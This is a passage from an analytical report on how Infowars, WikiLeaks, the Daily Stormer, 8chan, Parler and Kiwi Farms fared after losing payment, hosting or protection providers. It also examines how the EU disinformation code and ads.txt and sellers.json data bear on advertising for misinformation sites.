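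The store took in $165 million between 18 September 2015 and the end of 2018, according to court records described in The Independent's *Alex Jones pleaded for financial support as Infowars store made $165m*. That averages about $137,000 a day, almost exactly what the store took in on that Tuesday. One day could be unusual, but that day's sales show no sign of a collapse.

Sales at the Infowars store rose steeply in early 2020. It took $405,396 on one day in late January, when Jones was warning of food shortages, and about $810,000 on one day in late February. Buckets of long-life food accounted for at least $650,000 of the February sales. Infowars could evidently process a large volume of payments without PayPal. Its margins were also high. A manager estimated that $110,000 of food sales brought almost $70,000 in profit, and a beet supplement that cost Infowars $4 sold for $19.95.

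Annual revenue also rose. Bernard Pettingill, an economist who testified for the parents in August 2022, said it averaged $53.2 million a year from September 2015 to December 2018 and exceeded $64 million in 2021, according to a news report quoted in Hot Air's *Alex Jones has how much money?* (2022). That is a rise of about 20%. Michigan Public's *Alex Jones' defamation trials show the limits of deplatforming* (2022) gives a larger rise, from $53 million in 2018 to about $70 million in the latest financial year, based on Jones's testimony. The $53 million may well be Pettingill's average for several years, mistaken for the 2018 total.

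Pettingill's testimony contradicted Jones's claim that the bans had cost him millions, as Mediaite's *Despite Alex Jones’s Claims, InfoWars Made More Income After Being Deplatformed* (2022) pointed out. But sales could have risen and still been lower than without the bans. The pandemic and the 2020 election sharply increased demand for what Jones sold, and no similar business exists for comparison. Pettingill also had to work without Jones's tax returns.

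The bans seem to have hurt Jones. His daily audience had halved by October 2018, according to Vice. His father, who managed human resources at the company, testified in 2019 that loyal customers had stayed, some ordering by telephone, but new customers had become harder to find, according to WKBW's *New court documents in defamation suit provide insights into the inner working*. In 2019 and 2020 Jones sent at least 268 text messages asking people to tweet something for him. He told one colleague he was afraid he would have to lay people off.

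Megan Squire, a computer scientist at the Southern Poverty Law Center, found that traffic to the store held steady for about a year and a half after the platforms banned Jones. It fell during 2020, then rose around the election to its highest level since 2016. A business that cannot attract new customers may lose little at first if its existing ones are loyal, then lose more as they leave. Squire's data fit this pattern until the election, but the surge around it makes any slow decline hard to see.

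Infowars also had advantages that most publishers lack. When the platforms dropped it, it kept its domain registrar, its content delivery network and Cloudflare's protection, according to *InfoWars Videos, Podcasts, and Social Posts Have Disappeared* (Fleishman, 2018). Jones already had a radio audience before he joined social media, and he owned his video service. When no outside supplier would provide supplements for him to advertise, a company managed by his father bought them and sold them to Infowars at a markup.

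Alex Jones sued PayPal, accusing it of discriminating against him for his political views, then withdrew the suit to pursue arbitration, according to MediaPost's *Alex Jones Drops Suit Against PayPal*. The suit therefore did not settle whether PayPal had acted lawfully. PayPal's user agreement allowed it to drop a customer for any reason.

Defamation verdicts have threatened Infowars far more than any cut-off. A Texas jury awarded $45.2 million to one murdered child's parents in August 2022, and other families also sued. In October 2025 a judge ruled that the families could pursue Infowars's assets (Bloomberg Government, *Alex Jones Bankruptcy Doesn’t Shield Infowars Assets, Judge Says*, 2025). A court-appointed official later tried to license the Infowars name to The Onion, a satirical publication, but an appeals court blocked the plan, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

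### The payment blockade of WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks published genuine secret government documents, not fake news, but it is included here because it faced a fuller payment blockade than Infowars did. In December 2010, soon after it began releasing US diplomatic cables, PayPal, MasterCard, Visa Europe, Bank of America and Western Union stopped handling donations to it. Without the two large card networks, WikiLeaks had almost no way to accept cards.

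WikiLeaks said the blockade had cut off 95% of its income. Its spokesman, Kristinn Hrafnsson, explained that average monthly donations had fallen from more than €100,000 in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 in 2011, as Satter (2011) reported for the Associated Press in *Assange*. The accounts of the Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity that handled donations to WikiLeaks, broadly support this. They show donations of more than €1.3 million in 2010, €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012, according to Computerworld. Donations were therefore 89% below the 2010 level in 2011 and about 95% below it in 2012.

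However, 2010 was an unusual baseline. The foundation had passed on only €518 to WikiLeaks in 2009. In December 2010, with the cables in the news, supporters gave €103,000 through PayPal in four days and another €400,000 by bank transfer, Deseret News reported. Excluding December, donations averaged about €72,000 a month in 2010, and the fall from that level to 2011 was about 84%. Some of this fall would probably have happened without the blockade as public attention moved on. WikiLeaks claimed that the blockade had cost it more than $20 million, which is over ten years of donations at the 2010 rate.

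The effect on output was temporary. In October 2011 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, suspended publication so that its staff of about 20 could concentrate on raising money, and warned that WikiLeaks might not survive past the new year. But in 2012 it released more than two million emails from Syrian officials and companies. It spent €392,000 that year, received less than a fifth of that amount, and covered the difference from reserves. Donations from 2010 were therefore still paying for its work two years into the blockade. A site without reserves would have had to stop much sooner.

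### What replaced the card donations

WikiLeaks tried auctions, donations by mobile phone and appeals to wealthy supporters. In July 2012 it reopened card donations through a French payment service, but its income for the year still fell to half the 2011 level, which suggests that the blockade was no longer the only problem. But when the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit, began collecting for WikiLeaks in December 2012, donors gave nearly $60,000 in ten days, compared with about $88,700 in the Wau Holland accounts for the whole of 2012. Many people, especially Americans, were apparently still willing to give if someone they trusted made it easy.

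WikiLeaks raised little in bitcoin at first. It received about 3,050 bitcoins over 13 months, worth about $18,000 when donors sent them, according to Blockworks' *WikiLeaks’ crypto wakes up as Assange awaits extradition verdict*. Bitcoin Magazine estimated that by late 2016 the total had passed 4,000, worth about $177,000 when given. WikiLeaks kept most of them. Assange later said that the investment had returned more than 8,000% in three years and had kept the organisation going through the blockade. That return depended on a rise in bitcoin's price, which another publisher could not count on.

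WikiLeaks also won in court through DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected its card payments. DataCell sued Valitor, the card networks' partner in Iceland, for refusing to process them. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court called the refusal "baseless" and ordered Valitor to honour its contract with DataCell within 15 days or pay 800,000 krónur (about $6,800) for each day of delay, according to American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*.

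DataCell's lawyer said in American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling* that Valitor had resumed processing in May and that Visa Europe had promised in writing not to interfere. In 2019 a lower court ordered Valitor to pay 1.2 billion krónur, roughly $10 million, to DataCell and a second company, Sunshine Press Productions, according to Arion Bank's *Based on the conclusion of the District Court* (2019). Arion Bank, which owned Valitor, had to report the loss to its shareholders. Other payment companies may take this as a warning, at least in countries where courts will enforce such contracts. But WikiLeaks had to wait 28 months from the start of the blockade for the first ruling, and by then interest in the cables had long faded.

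### Which kinds of income survived

Sales of a publisher's own goods held up best. Infowars needed a card processor, but not PayPal in particular. In its bankruptcy filings, it complained that card processors were unwilling to work with it, but also mentioned the processing fees it was paying. A bookshop also kept selling Valizadeh's book after Amazon dropped it. American Free Press showed that directly sold ads can survive too, though perhaps on a small scale.

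Income from ad networks and card donations was more fragile because both depend on outside companies, and a small site may not be able to replace several of them at once. Cryptocurrency kept some money coming in, and Squire told Michigan Public that all the extremists she studies use it. She and her colleagues traced millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from anonymous donors to Jones and to Nick Fuentes, a white supremacist broadcaster whom PayPal had also banned. But she said cryptocurrency is volatile and not always simple to convert into ordinary money. Most sites have no supporters rich and devoted enough to give that much.

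A publisher with a profitable store still needs a bank. During Infowars's bankruptcy, Axos Bank closed the company's accounts, citing unauthorised transactions, and its balances dropped from more than $2 million to zero, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bank that Handles Infowars Money Appears to Be Cutting Ties*. Infowars doubted that it could find another bank, and the closure seems to have alarmed it more than any other cut-off.

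Nearly all the income that remained after the cutoffs came from people who knew the publisher and wanted to support it or buy from it. The Veles operators had no such following. Their readers came from Facebook links, often without knowing who ran the site, and few would have bought products from the operators or donated to them. Infowars and WikiLeaks are therefore poor guides to what happens when an anonymous site loses its ads. They are also famous partly because they survived, whereas a small site that closes for lack of money seldom gets news coverage.

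## Sites dropped by their hosting and protection providers

A site that loses its host or its protection against attack can go offline within hours, but it usually comes back. A site that loses its ads may keep publishing for months. The four best-documented cases of sites losing hosting or protection are the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site; 8chan, an anonymous message board; Parler, a social network popular with the American far right; and Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment. All four returned, mostly to smaller audiences, and the longest outage lasted about three months.

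Providers dropped these four sites mainly over violence or hatred. One false claim also played a part, but it was about Cloudflare, one of the providers, not the news. The cases are therefore weak evidence on whether a hosting company would drop a site for false news. Unlike the Veles sites, these four also had loyal users who would look for a new address. But they relied on people recognising them, so starting again under a new name was harder for them than for the owner of a Veles site.

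### The Daily Stormer

In August 2017 the Daily Stormer promoted the "Unite the Right" rally of white supremacists in Charlottesville, Virginia, then mocked the people killed and injured there. GoDaddy cancelled the site's domain registration, and over the next two days Google and Tucows refused to register it. Cloudflare withdrew its protection the same week. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, wrote that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. He added that hackers had asked the company to stop protecting the site so that they could knock it offline.

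BitMitigate, a company founded that year as an alternative to Cloudflare, took over the site's protection. Nobody seems to have published exactly how many days the site was offline. Cloudflare's *Terminating Service for 8Chan* (2019) describes a "brief interruption", while Han and colleagues found that the site had trouble staying online for more than two years. Both descriptions may be right, because the site quickly found new protection but kept losing its domains. It changed domain about 16 times, and most of the domains lasted only days or weeks. It eventually settled with VanwaTech, a host that advertised its neutrality, and R01, a Russian registrar.

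Squire's *Bad Gateway* measured the site's popularity with two public lists of the million most popular domains. Cisco's Umbrella list ranks domains by how often users of a Cisco service look up their addresses. Alexa's list, since discontinued, relied mainly on data from people who had installed its browser extension. On the Umbrella list, the site had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level by late November 2017. On Alexa's, some of the early replacement addresses ranked nearly as high as the original, and the lasting decline began only around early 2020. Both lists show that the site ended up much less popular, but they differ on how soon the cut-offs took effect.

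The Daily Stormer's recognisable name made it easier to remove. In 2022 its editor, Andrew Anglin, told a supporter who wanted to copy the site not to put "dailystormer" in the address, because registrars would be more likely to cancel it and Google would bury it in search results. The Daily Stormer closed in April 2026, more than eight years after GoDaddy dropped it.

### 8chan

Three men who carried out mass shootings in 2019 posted manifestos on 8chan. After the third attack, in El Paso, Texas, in August, Cloudflare ended its protection and Tucows cancelled the domain registration. Cloudflare predicted that 8chan would soon move to a competitor, as the Daily Stormer had. Within a day, Epik, a registrar that served many far-right sites, took over the registration, and BitMitigate, which Epik had bought, provided protection. Epik dropped 8chan two days later.

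8chan was mostly offline for about three months before it relaunched as 8kun in November 2019. Its administrators may have chosen some of this downtime. Fortune (2019) reported that 8chan's founder, Fredrick Brennan, who had left in 2016, said they took the site down themselves in the first hours after Cloudflare dropped it.

8chan ranked 886th on Alexa's list in March 2019, when the Christchurch gunman's manifesto brought it worldwide attention. From 2020 the new site often ranked outside the top million. The March peak exaggerates the fall, but Squire found a clear drop on both lists. An American University analysis quoted in The Forward concluded that 8chan had survived but was harder for potential new users to reach.

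An earlier incident suggests that much of 8chan's loss of traffic in 2019 came from users not knowing where to find it. In January 2015 a registrar cancelled the site's domain because of child sexual abuse images, but let its founder, Fredrick Brennan, redirect visitors to a new address. The site regained its previous ranking in less than a month. In 2019 it had no redirect and came back under another name.

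### Parler

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler went offline on 11 January. It relaunched on 25 February, 45 days later, according to *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023), but Han and colleagues put the outage at about a month. SkySilk, a small Los Angeles company, took over the hosting, although Han and colleagues name the new host as Beelastic.

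Parler had about 2.3 million daily users before the cut-off and between 700,000 and 1 million active users a year later. It would probably have shrunk anyway, because its use had multiplied after the November 2020 election and risen again after the Capitol attack.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether Parler's users spent less time on fringe networks after Parler shut down. They drew on two panels of Americans who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing for payment, one of 76,677 desktop users and one of 36,028 phone users. From these panels, they compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had hardly used Parler but had used other fringe networks, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how each group's daily visits changed between December and the shutdown.

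On phones, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, and the chance of visiting another fringe network rose by 15.9 points. On desktops, the chance of visiting Parler fell by 7.4 points, and the chance of visiting another fringe network rose by 10.9 points. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the use of all fringe networks together, including Parler, but their samples were small enough that they could have missed a change of a few points in either direction.

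The two groups' daily visits moved in parallel during December, which supports the comparison. But the comparison group used the same networks that Parler's users were joining, and the newcomers may have made those networks more active, in which case the true increase would be larger than the estimate. The study also covers only the 45 days of the shutdown and counts visits, not what people read.

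Parler tightened its rules after its return. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that posts became less toxic and that users shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles but more links to questionable sources. This is the only direct evidence on unreliable news from the four cases.

### Kiwi Farms

In August 2022 a member of the forum Kiwi Farms falsely told police that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum, and Cloudflare did so 12 days later, on 3 September. DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, dropped the forum on 5 September, and a third protection company, DiamWall, followed on 15 September. In October, Zayo, Lumen and other large networks that carry traffic between internet providers also began to block the forum.

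Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that the forum was completely offline for a total of 15 days, on 19–26 September and 23–29 October. It moved to VanwaTech, which also hosted the Daily Stormer, and then to 1776 Solutions, a company the forum's owner had founded.

Vu and colleagues had unusually complete data. They had copied all 10.1 million of the forum's public posts since 2013 and 525,000 messages from its two Telegram channels. They also used daily estimates of visits to its six main web addresses from July to December 2022. Members moved to Telegram during the outages and returned when the forum came back online. By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits had fallen by about half.

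The fall was far larger than normal day-to-day variation. When one day from before Cloudflare's exit and one from after it are picked at random, the later day has fewer posts about 95% of the time, although the later period includes the days when the forum was offline. Activity at Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival, hardly changed, so a general decline in such forums probably does not explain the fall. But the data end only two months after the forum's second return, too soon to show whether the loss lasted.

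Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual members left, compared with about half of the core members. These figures probably overstate the effect of the 2022 cut-offs, because they appear to count everyone who had posted since 2013. Someone who wrote one message in 2015 and never came back would count as having left because of the cut-offs. The halving of daily activity is better evidence of their effect.

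The publicity also brought in new people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare dropped it, and visits roughly doubled for a few days. Vu and colleagues counted 1,488 newcomers who posted after the cut-off. For the first few weeks, the newcomers' posts were more toxic than those of existing members.

Kiwi Farms had already lost access to Google's AdSense, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard in 2016, and Vu and colleagues found no effect on its overall activity. This is a counterexample to Han and colleagues' suggestion that losing income hurts a site more than losing a host. A forum's members write for free, so it can produce as much as before on very little money. Return of Kings could not do the same because it paid an editor and contributors.

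The owner of Kiwi Farms responded by replacing as many suppliers as he could. He set up servers in several countries, bought his own machines and wrote a filter against attacks, which was working by March 2023 (Yen 2025, *Cutting a Hydra's Head*). Even so, from May to July 2023 the forum operated mainly on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. It later stayed online when a fault at Cloudflare disrupted X and ChatGPT for several hours on 18 November 2025. Yen points out that most site owners lack the skill or determination to replace their suppliers in this way.

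### What the measures of reach leave out

Squire concludes that cut-offs reduce a site's reach even when it returns, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the Parler shutdown was ineffective. These findings are compatible because Squire followed domains and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed people. A domain's ranking falls when its visitors leave, whether they give up such material or find it elsewhere, so the Parler shutdown would have looked like a success if judged by domain rankings alone.

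Rankings also reflect visits only roughly. A site that drops from 50,000th to 100,000th place has not necessarily lost half its visitors, because its rank also depends on other sites' traffic. The Umbrella list counts attempts to reach a site as well as successful visits. 8chan had one of its best rankings on that list, about 77,000th, on 5–7 August 2019, as its providers were dropping it. Each address also has its own rank, so a site whose visitors are spread over several addresses looks less popular than it is. Vu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up visits to all six Kiwi Farms addresses.

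Squire's cases may understate the effect of cut-offs, because all four of the sites or broadcasters in *Bad Gateway* decided to carry on. Any site that gave up after losing its host would not be in the sample. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Bad Gateway* and cited its findings when calling on infrastructure companies to do more to remove extremist sites (ADL, 2023).

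Squire also found that cut-offs are less effective when sites are warned first. Reddit restricted TheDonald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, for months before banning it in June 2020. By then its members had built a separate website that regularly ranked among Alexa's top 10,000. The registrar DreamHost gave Kiwi Farms 14 days to find a replacement when it dropped the forum in 2021, and the forum stayed online.

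Dropping Parler and Kiwi Farms may have had different results because their users had different alternatives. Parler's users could find much the same posts on Gab or Telegram, while Kiwi Farms members showed little interest in Lolcow Farm. Fake-news sites that copy one another's stories are more like Parler. Removing one would deprive its owner of visits, but its readers could easily find the same stories elsewhere.

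### Why hosting is easy to replace

Many companies sell the storage and connection that a host provides. Han and colleagues found that 90 networks delivered the pages of the 440 misinformation sites they studied. An owner who has a backup can move a site fairly easily by copying the files to a new host and changing the record that tells browsers where to find the site. Most of the sites in the study would not have to be rebuilt, because 68% of them ran on WordPress, free publishing software that many hosts support.

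Sites that ordinary hosts refuse can turn to "bulletproof" hosts, which lease servers to customers who expect complaints. The security company Intel 471 (2026) reports that these hosts have permissive rules, respond slowly or not at all to reports of abuse, and often operate in countries where the authorities are unlikely to intervene. Many also work through resellers and keep changing their equipment, which makes them hard to shut down. According to Intel 471, several dominant firms have disappeared and many smaller ones have replaced them. Another security company, Silent Push, monitors more than 200 bulletproof hosts.

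Bulletproof hosts mainly serve cybercriminals, though Qurium (2024) found the Russian influence operation Doppelganger using them too. A site that publishes false but legal stories rarely needs a bulletproof host, because few ordinary hosts have rules against misinformation.

Some services have far fewer suppliers. Only about 15 companies run the largest networks that connect internet providers, and when several of them blocked Kiwi Farms, its owner had to find routes around them. Suppliers can also be more reluctant to act when there are few alternatives. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company that certifies the identity of dark-web sites, said it would withdraw its certificates from Kiwi Farms. It postponed the decision the next day, after someone pointed out that only one other company issued such certificates.

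### What replacement protection costs

Protection against attack is harder to replace cheaply. Han and colleagues found that around 2021 BitMitigate charged $159 a month for its business service and DDoS-Guard charged up to $1,000. If a site earned $0.70 per thousand page views, as the Global Disinformation Index assumes, it would need about 227,000 views a month to pay for BitMitigate and 1.4 million to pay for DDoS-Guard's most expensive plan. The young man in Veles who made about €200 a month would have spent most of it on BitMitigate. Boris, who made about $4,000 a month, could have paid for either service.

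DDoS-Guard also had a free plan, which covered attacks of up to 1.5 terabits per second. Cloudflare's network could absorb 67 terabits per second, and Han and colleagues were unsure whether the smaller companies' free plans would withstand a serious attack. Knocking an unprotected site offline can cost as little as $10, according to Vu and colleagues.

However, a small fake-news site may never need to pay for protection. The sites that lost Cloudflare had made many enemies, some of whom were waiting to attack. An obscure site full of copied or invented stories is less likely to draw attackers. If someone did attack it, the owner could abandon the address and open another, as Burim and the Kumanovo operators routinely did for other reasons.

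### The providers' rules

Hosts that have rules against hateful content often fail to enforce them. In 2021, OVH and DigitalOcean both prohibited racially offensive material, but Han and colleagues found that each hosted a site labelled as hate speech. Cloudflare served nine of the 30 hate sites in their sample, more than any other provider.

The best-known cases of Cloudflare dropping a site were exceptions to its stated policy. On 31 August 2022 it said that it preferred to act on court orders rather than popular opinion, and that offensive content alone was not a reason to drop a customer. Three days later it dropped the forum Kiwi Farms, citing an immediate threat to human life, but still said that a legal process would have been the right way to decide. DDoS-Guard and DiamWall also dropped the forum, while saying that policing their customers' content was not their job.

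Yen wrote in December 2025 that delivery networks still stress that they do not control the content they carry. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets out what online companies must do about illegal content, such a company may count as a carrier of temporary copies, with limited liability, or as a host, with greater responsibilities. Neither category would require it to drop a customer for publishing something false but legal.

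## The EU code's promise to stop funding disinformation sites

In June 2022, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed a European code, promising to keep advertising money away from publishers of disinformation. Google's 2016 rule had covered only Google's own business, whereas the European Commission wanted the whole advertising industry to join the code. In a sample of 461 misinformation sites, three large ad networks had by January 2024 dropped between 37% and 51% of those they had served two years earlier. They mostly dropped sites with few readers, and two of the three networks are not on the lists of signatories.

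### What the companies promised

The Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022 after the Commission found gaps. Three of its commitments concern ad placement, according to *The Code*, on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website. Companies that sell or place ads promise to "defund the dissemination of disinformation", to keep disinformation out of the ads themselves, and to work with others who handle publishers' money, such as payment services, online shops and crowdfunding sites. However, the February 2025 list of 42 signatories includes no payment company.

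These promises are limited in scope. Each company chooses which measures to sign up to. A trade association such as IAB Europe, which represents online advertising firms, promises only to tell its members about the code, so its signature does not bind them. The code also applies only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so a signatory can show ads to American readers of an American conspiracy site without breaking the code.

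The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) excludes satire, reporting errors and "clearly identified partisan news and commentary" from its definition of disinformation. Many of the larger sites on researchers' lists could claim to be partisan news and therefore fall outside the definition.

On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, on which national regulators sit, endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The change took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission. Signing is still voluntary, but signatories whose platforms or search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU now face a yearly independent audit of whether they keep their promises. Regulators can also use the code as a benchmark when they judge whether a company of that size is doing enough to reduce the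 risks that the Act covers.

Several companies cut back their commitments just before the audits began. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the large platforms' commitments in 2022 and early 2025. On average, the platforms had committed to 6.6 of the 13 measures on ad placement in 2022 and to 4.1 in early 2025. Across the whole code, Microsoft's advertising business went from 49 measures to 21, and Google's from 69 to 42. Democracy Reporting International has signed the code and campaigns for strict enforcement, but its counts come from the companies' own documents.

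### Which promises remain in 2026

Google and Microsoft are the most important remaining signatories for defunding disinformation, because both place ads on many other companies' websites. Their March 2026 reports list different measures under the code's defunding commitment (Google, 2026; Microsoft, 2026).

| Measure | What the company promises | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | To enforce rules that keep ads away from disinformation | No | Yes |
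| 1.2 | To tighten its checks on who may earn money from ads | No | Yes |
| 1.3 | To show advertisers where their ads appear | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | To give independent auditors access to its data | Yes | No |
| 1.6 | To support tools that help advertisers avoid disinformation | Yes | Yes |

The missing measure, 1.4, applies to companies that buy ads. Google still promises to help advertisers avoid disinformation sites, but it makes no promise under the code to refuse those sites itself. Google's own rules bar ads on pages that make unreliable claims, but it could relax those rules without breaking the code. Google (2025) listed the same three measures in September 2025 and reported no new steps to carry them out.

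Microsoft promises more, but its figures suggest that publishers lost very little money. It blocked 202 domains worldwide in 2025, partly on the advice of its own analysts of foreign influence operations. Its estimates of the advertising it withheld in each EU country add up to about €31,800 for the year, or roughly €160 per domain, with nearly half of the total in Italy. Microsoft made these estimates by multiplying page views by an average ad price, and scaled them up to a full year because it had suitable data only from 19 August.

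This estimate could be too low for pages with several ads, and too high for sites that filled the empty space with another network's ads. Some of the domains probably belonged to sponsored operators, who would be barely affected by losing the revenue. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Microsoft withdrew in 2025 from the measure that gives auditors access. *But did they really?*, an analysis of the platforms' first reports, from early 2023, found several figures missing, incomplete or unreliable.

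### How two public files reveal a business tie

Researchers who do not trust the companies' reports can use ads.txt and sellers.json files instead. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, introduced the two files after fraudsters sold ad space in the names of well-known websites. A publisher posts an ads.txt file on its site listing the companies that may sell its ad space. An ad network or exchange posts a sellers.json file listing the sellers it pays.

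Suppose the ads.txt file of example-news.com has a line with the name of an ad network, the account number 12345 and the word "DIRECT". The line means that the publisher controls account 12345 and deals with the network itself. If the line had "RESELLER" instead, the publisher would be letting another company sell the space. A researcher can then look up account 12345 in the network's sellers.json file. If the file lists the account under the publisher of example-news.com, the publisher and the network have both confirmed the relationship.

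Neither a site's ads.txt file nor an ad network's list of publishers proves much on its own. A fake-news site can copy lines from a respectable newspaper's ads.txt file to look well connected, and an ad network can list famous publishers it does not serve. Invented or outdated entries are common even on ordinary sites. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) compared 251 misinformation sites with 251 other sites of similar popularity. On 83% of the misinformation sites and 65% of the others, the ads.txt file included at least one account number that the ad company did not list.

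A match is also weaker evidence if only the account number agrees. The account is real, but it may belong to someone else whose number the site has copied or shares. Ad companies can mark an account holder's name as confidential, so a researcher cannot always tell who owns the account. Even a confirmed tie shows only that the network accepts the publisher as a seller, not how many ads the network placed or how much it paid.

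### What changed between 2021 and 2024

In *Before & After*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) used the two files to check whether ad networks had left misinformation sites after the code. They compiled a list of 2,469 sites from earlier research and from ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, leaving out satire where the ratings identified it. They compared the sites' files from January 2024 with those they had collected in December 2021 for *Who Funds Misinformation?* Of these sites, 461 had an ads.txt file and at least one direct account that an ad network confirmed in both periods.

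Google had ties with 51% fewer of these sites in January 2024 than in December 2021. The number fell by 43% at Lijit, a smaller ad network, and by 37% at Amazon. At the other six of the nine largest networks, it fell by at most 5.4%.

These differences do not match who signed the code. Neither Lijit nor Amazon's advertising business is on the 2025 list of signatories or the European Commission's earlier one, although Twitch, a video service Amazon owns, is on both. Microsoft signed, but its ad exchange was among the six that dropped hardly any sites. If the code had been the main reason for the cut-offs, the signatories should have dropped more sites than the non-signatories.

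The timing is uncertain too. Signatories had six months from June 2022 to carry out their promises, and the study has only one set of files from before that date and one from after. A network that dropped a site in early 2022 would appear to have acted after the code.

The sample may also understate the effect of the cut-offs because it leaves out the sites for which demonetisation would have mattered most. The study included only sites that had an ads.txt file in January 2024, which excluded sites that had lost their ads and then closed or removed the file before that date.

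### Did the networks drop only unimportant sites?

Papadogiannakis and colleagues found traffic estimates for 95% of the sites. They classed the most-visited fifth as "popular", which meant 88 sites with more than about 290,000 visits each in January 2024, and the other 351 as unpopular. Nearly all the sites that Google, Lijit and Amazon cut off were unpopular. Google had cut off 96% of the least-visited fifth and almost none of the most-visited fifth. Amazon and Microsoft had ties with more of the popular sites than they had two years earlier.

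A second measure of popularity gave a similar result. Media Bias/Fact Check labels each site's traffic as minimal, low, medium or high. More than 70% of the sites with minimal traffic had lost their ties with each of the three networks. Papadogiannakis and colleagues concluded that the networks had dropped only insignificant sites and the code had made no significant difference to the misinformation business.

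However, the study measured traffic after the cut-offs. Suppose a site had 400,000 visits a month in 2021, lost Google's ads, paid its writers less and was down to 200,000 a month by January 2024. The study would count it as an unpopular site that Google had dropped, although it was popular when Google dropped it. Something like this may have happened to Return of Kings, whose owner said it had lost half its traffic. If this happened often, the study would make the networks look more lenient towards popular sites than they were.

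In an appendix, Papadogiannakis and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing the sites' ranks in Tranco, a public ranking of popular domains, in June 2021 and June 2023. The misinformation sites' median rank worsened by 42%, but the median for a set of real news sites also worsened, by 35%. The misinformation sites' mean rank improved by 9%. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two years (p = 0.16), and the researchers concluded that the sites' popularity had not changed much.

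This comparison is inconclusive because it groups all the misinformation sites together. If the dropped sites lost readers while the others gained them, the overall spread of ranks could have stayed the same. The ranking also includes only fairly popular domains, so it probably left out many of the least-visited sites. A better test would compare the June 2021 ranks of the sites that Google later dropped with those of the sites it kept. Papadogiannakis and colleagues had the data for this comparison but did not report it.

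Lost income probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Some of the sites had hardly any visitors and others had millions a month, a gap far larger than a site would cross by losing half its readers. The networks most likely left small sites far more often than large ones, but the study may exaggerate the difference.

The networks may also have dropped small sites for reasons unrelated to misinformation. Owners abandon small sites, and a network may close accounts that no longer earn anything. Two reviewers checked the full list of 2,469 sites and agreed that 568 were inactive, including some whose addresses still worked but were up for sale. A control group of small recipe or sports sites would have shown whether Google was closing small accounts of every kind. Papadogiannakis and colleagues argue that they did not need one because they only asked whether ads had disappeared from misinformation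 sites, not whether the code was the cause. But without one, the 51% fall at Google is weak evidence that it was enforcing a policy against misinformation.

Papadogiannakis and colleagues compared unreliable sites with ordinary news sites only once, in July 2024, using about 7,000 news sites that Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, had graded by credibility. Google had ties with almost as large a share of the least credible sites as of the most credible. This is consistent with Google not choosing sites mainly by their accuracy.

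Small sites can still matter to the people who run them. At $0.70 per thousand page views, a site with 290,000 visits a month would earn about $200 if each visitor opened one page, which is about as much as the 20-year-old in Veles made. The operators in Kumanovo ran more than 70 sites at once, so they could have lost a good income even if none of the sites they lost was popular. Papadogiannakis and colleagues could not have detected such a loss because they counted sites, not operators. Their finding is more discouraging for anyone who wants to reduce the number of people who read false stories, since most of those readers visit the popular sites.

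### How much advertising was left

A site that lost Google, Lijit or Amazon could still carry ads. In January 2024, 1,132 of the 2,469 sites had an ads.txt file, and 985 had at least one account that an ad network confirmed. By July 2024, Google and another network, Underdog Media, each had direct ties with more than 400 of the sites. One conspiracy site, What Really Happened, had confirmed accounts with 196 networks.

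Papadogiannakis and colleagues checked whether such ties led to real ads by sending an automated browser to the 1,889 sites that both reviewers considered active. They set it up to imitate men and women in the Netherlands, Greece and the United States. They found ads on 392 sites. Google served ads on 272 of them, Revcontent on 81 and Microsoft on 35. The advertisers included 23 of the 500 largest American companies.

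These 392 sites make up about a fifth of the active ones, whereas Han and colleagues found ads on 62.7% of the sites they studied in 2021. The two studies used different lists and different ways of detecting ads, so the gap doesn't prove that advertising has declined. The totals also combine all three countries, and the study does not separate ads shown to American visitors, which would not have broken the code, from those shown to European visitors.

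### How dark pools let sites back in

A site that an exchange has refused can still sell its ad space there through another company's account. Sharing an account is often legitimate. A publisher that owns several newspapers may use one account for all of them, and small publishers often let a specialist company manage their ads. The exchange checks the account holder and pays it the advertisers' money, and the account holder passes on each publisher's share.

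The account becomes a dark pool when unrelated sites share it. An advertiser's software can identify an account that the exchange has approved, but it cannot reliably identify which site will show the ad. If the account holder does not check its clients carefully, a misinformation site can sell ad space through the same account as respectable sites. Vekaria and colleagues compare this to money laundering because the buyer can no longer see where the ad space came from.

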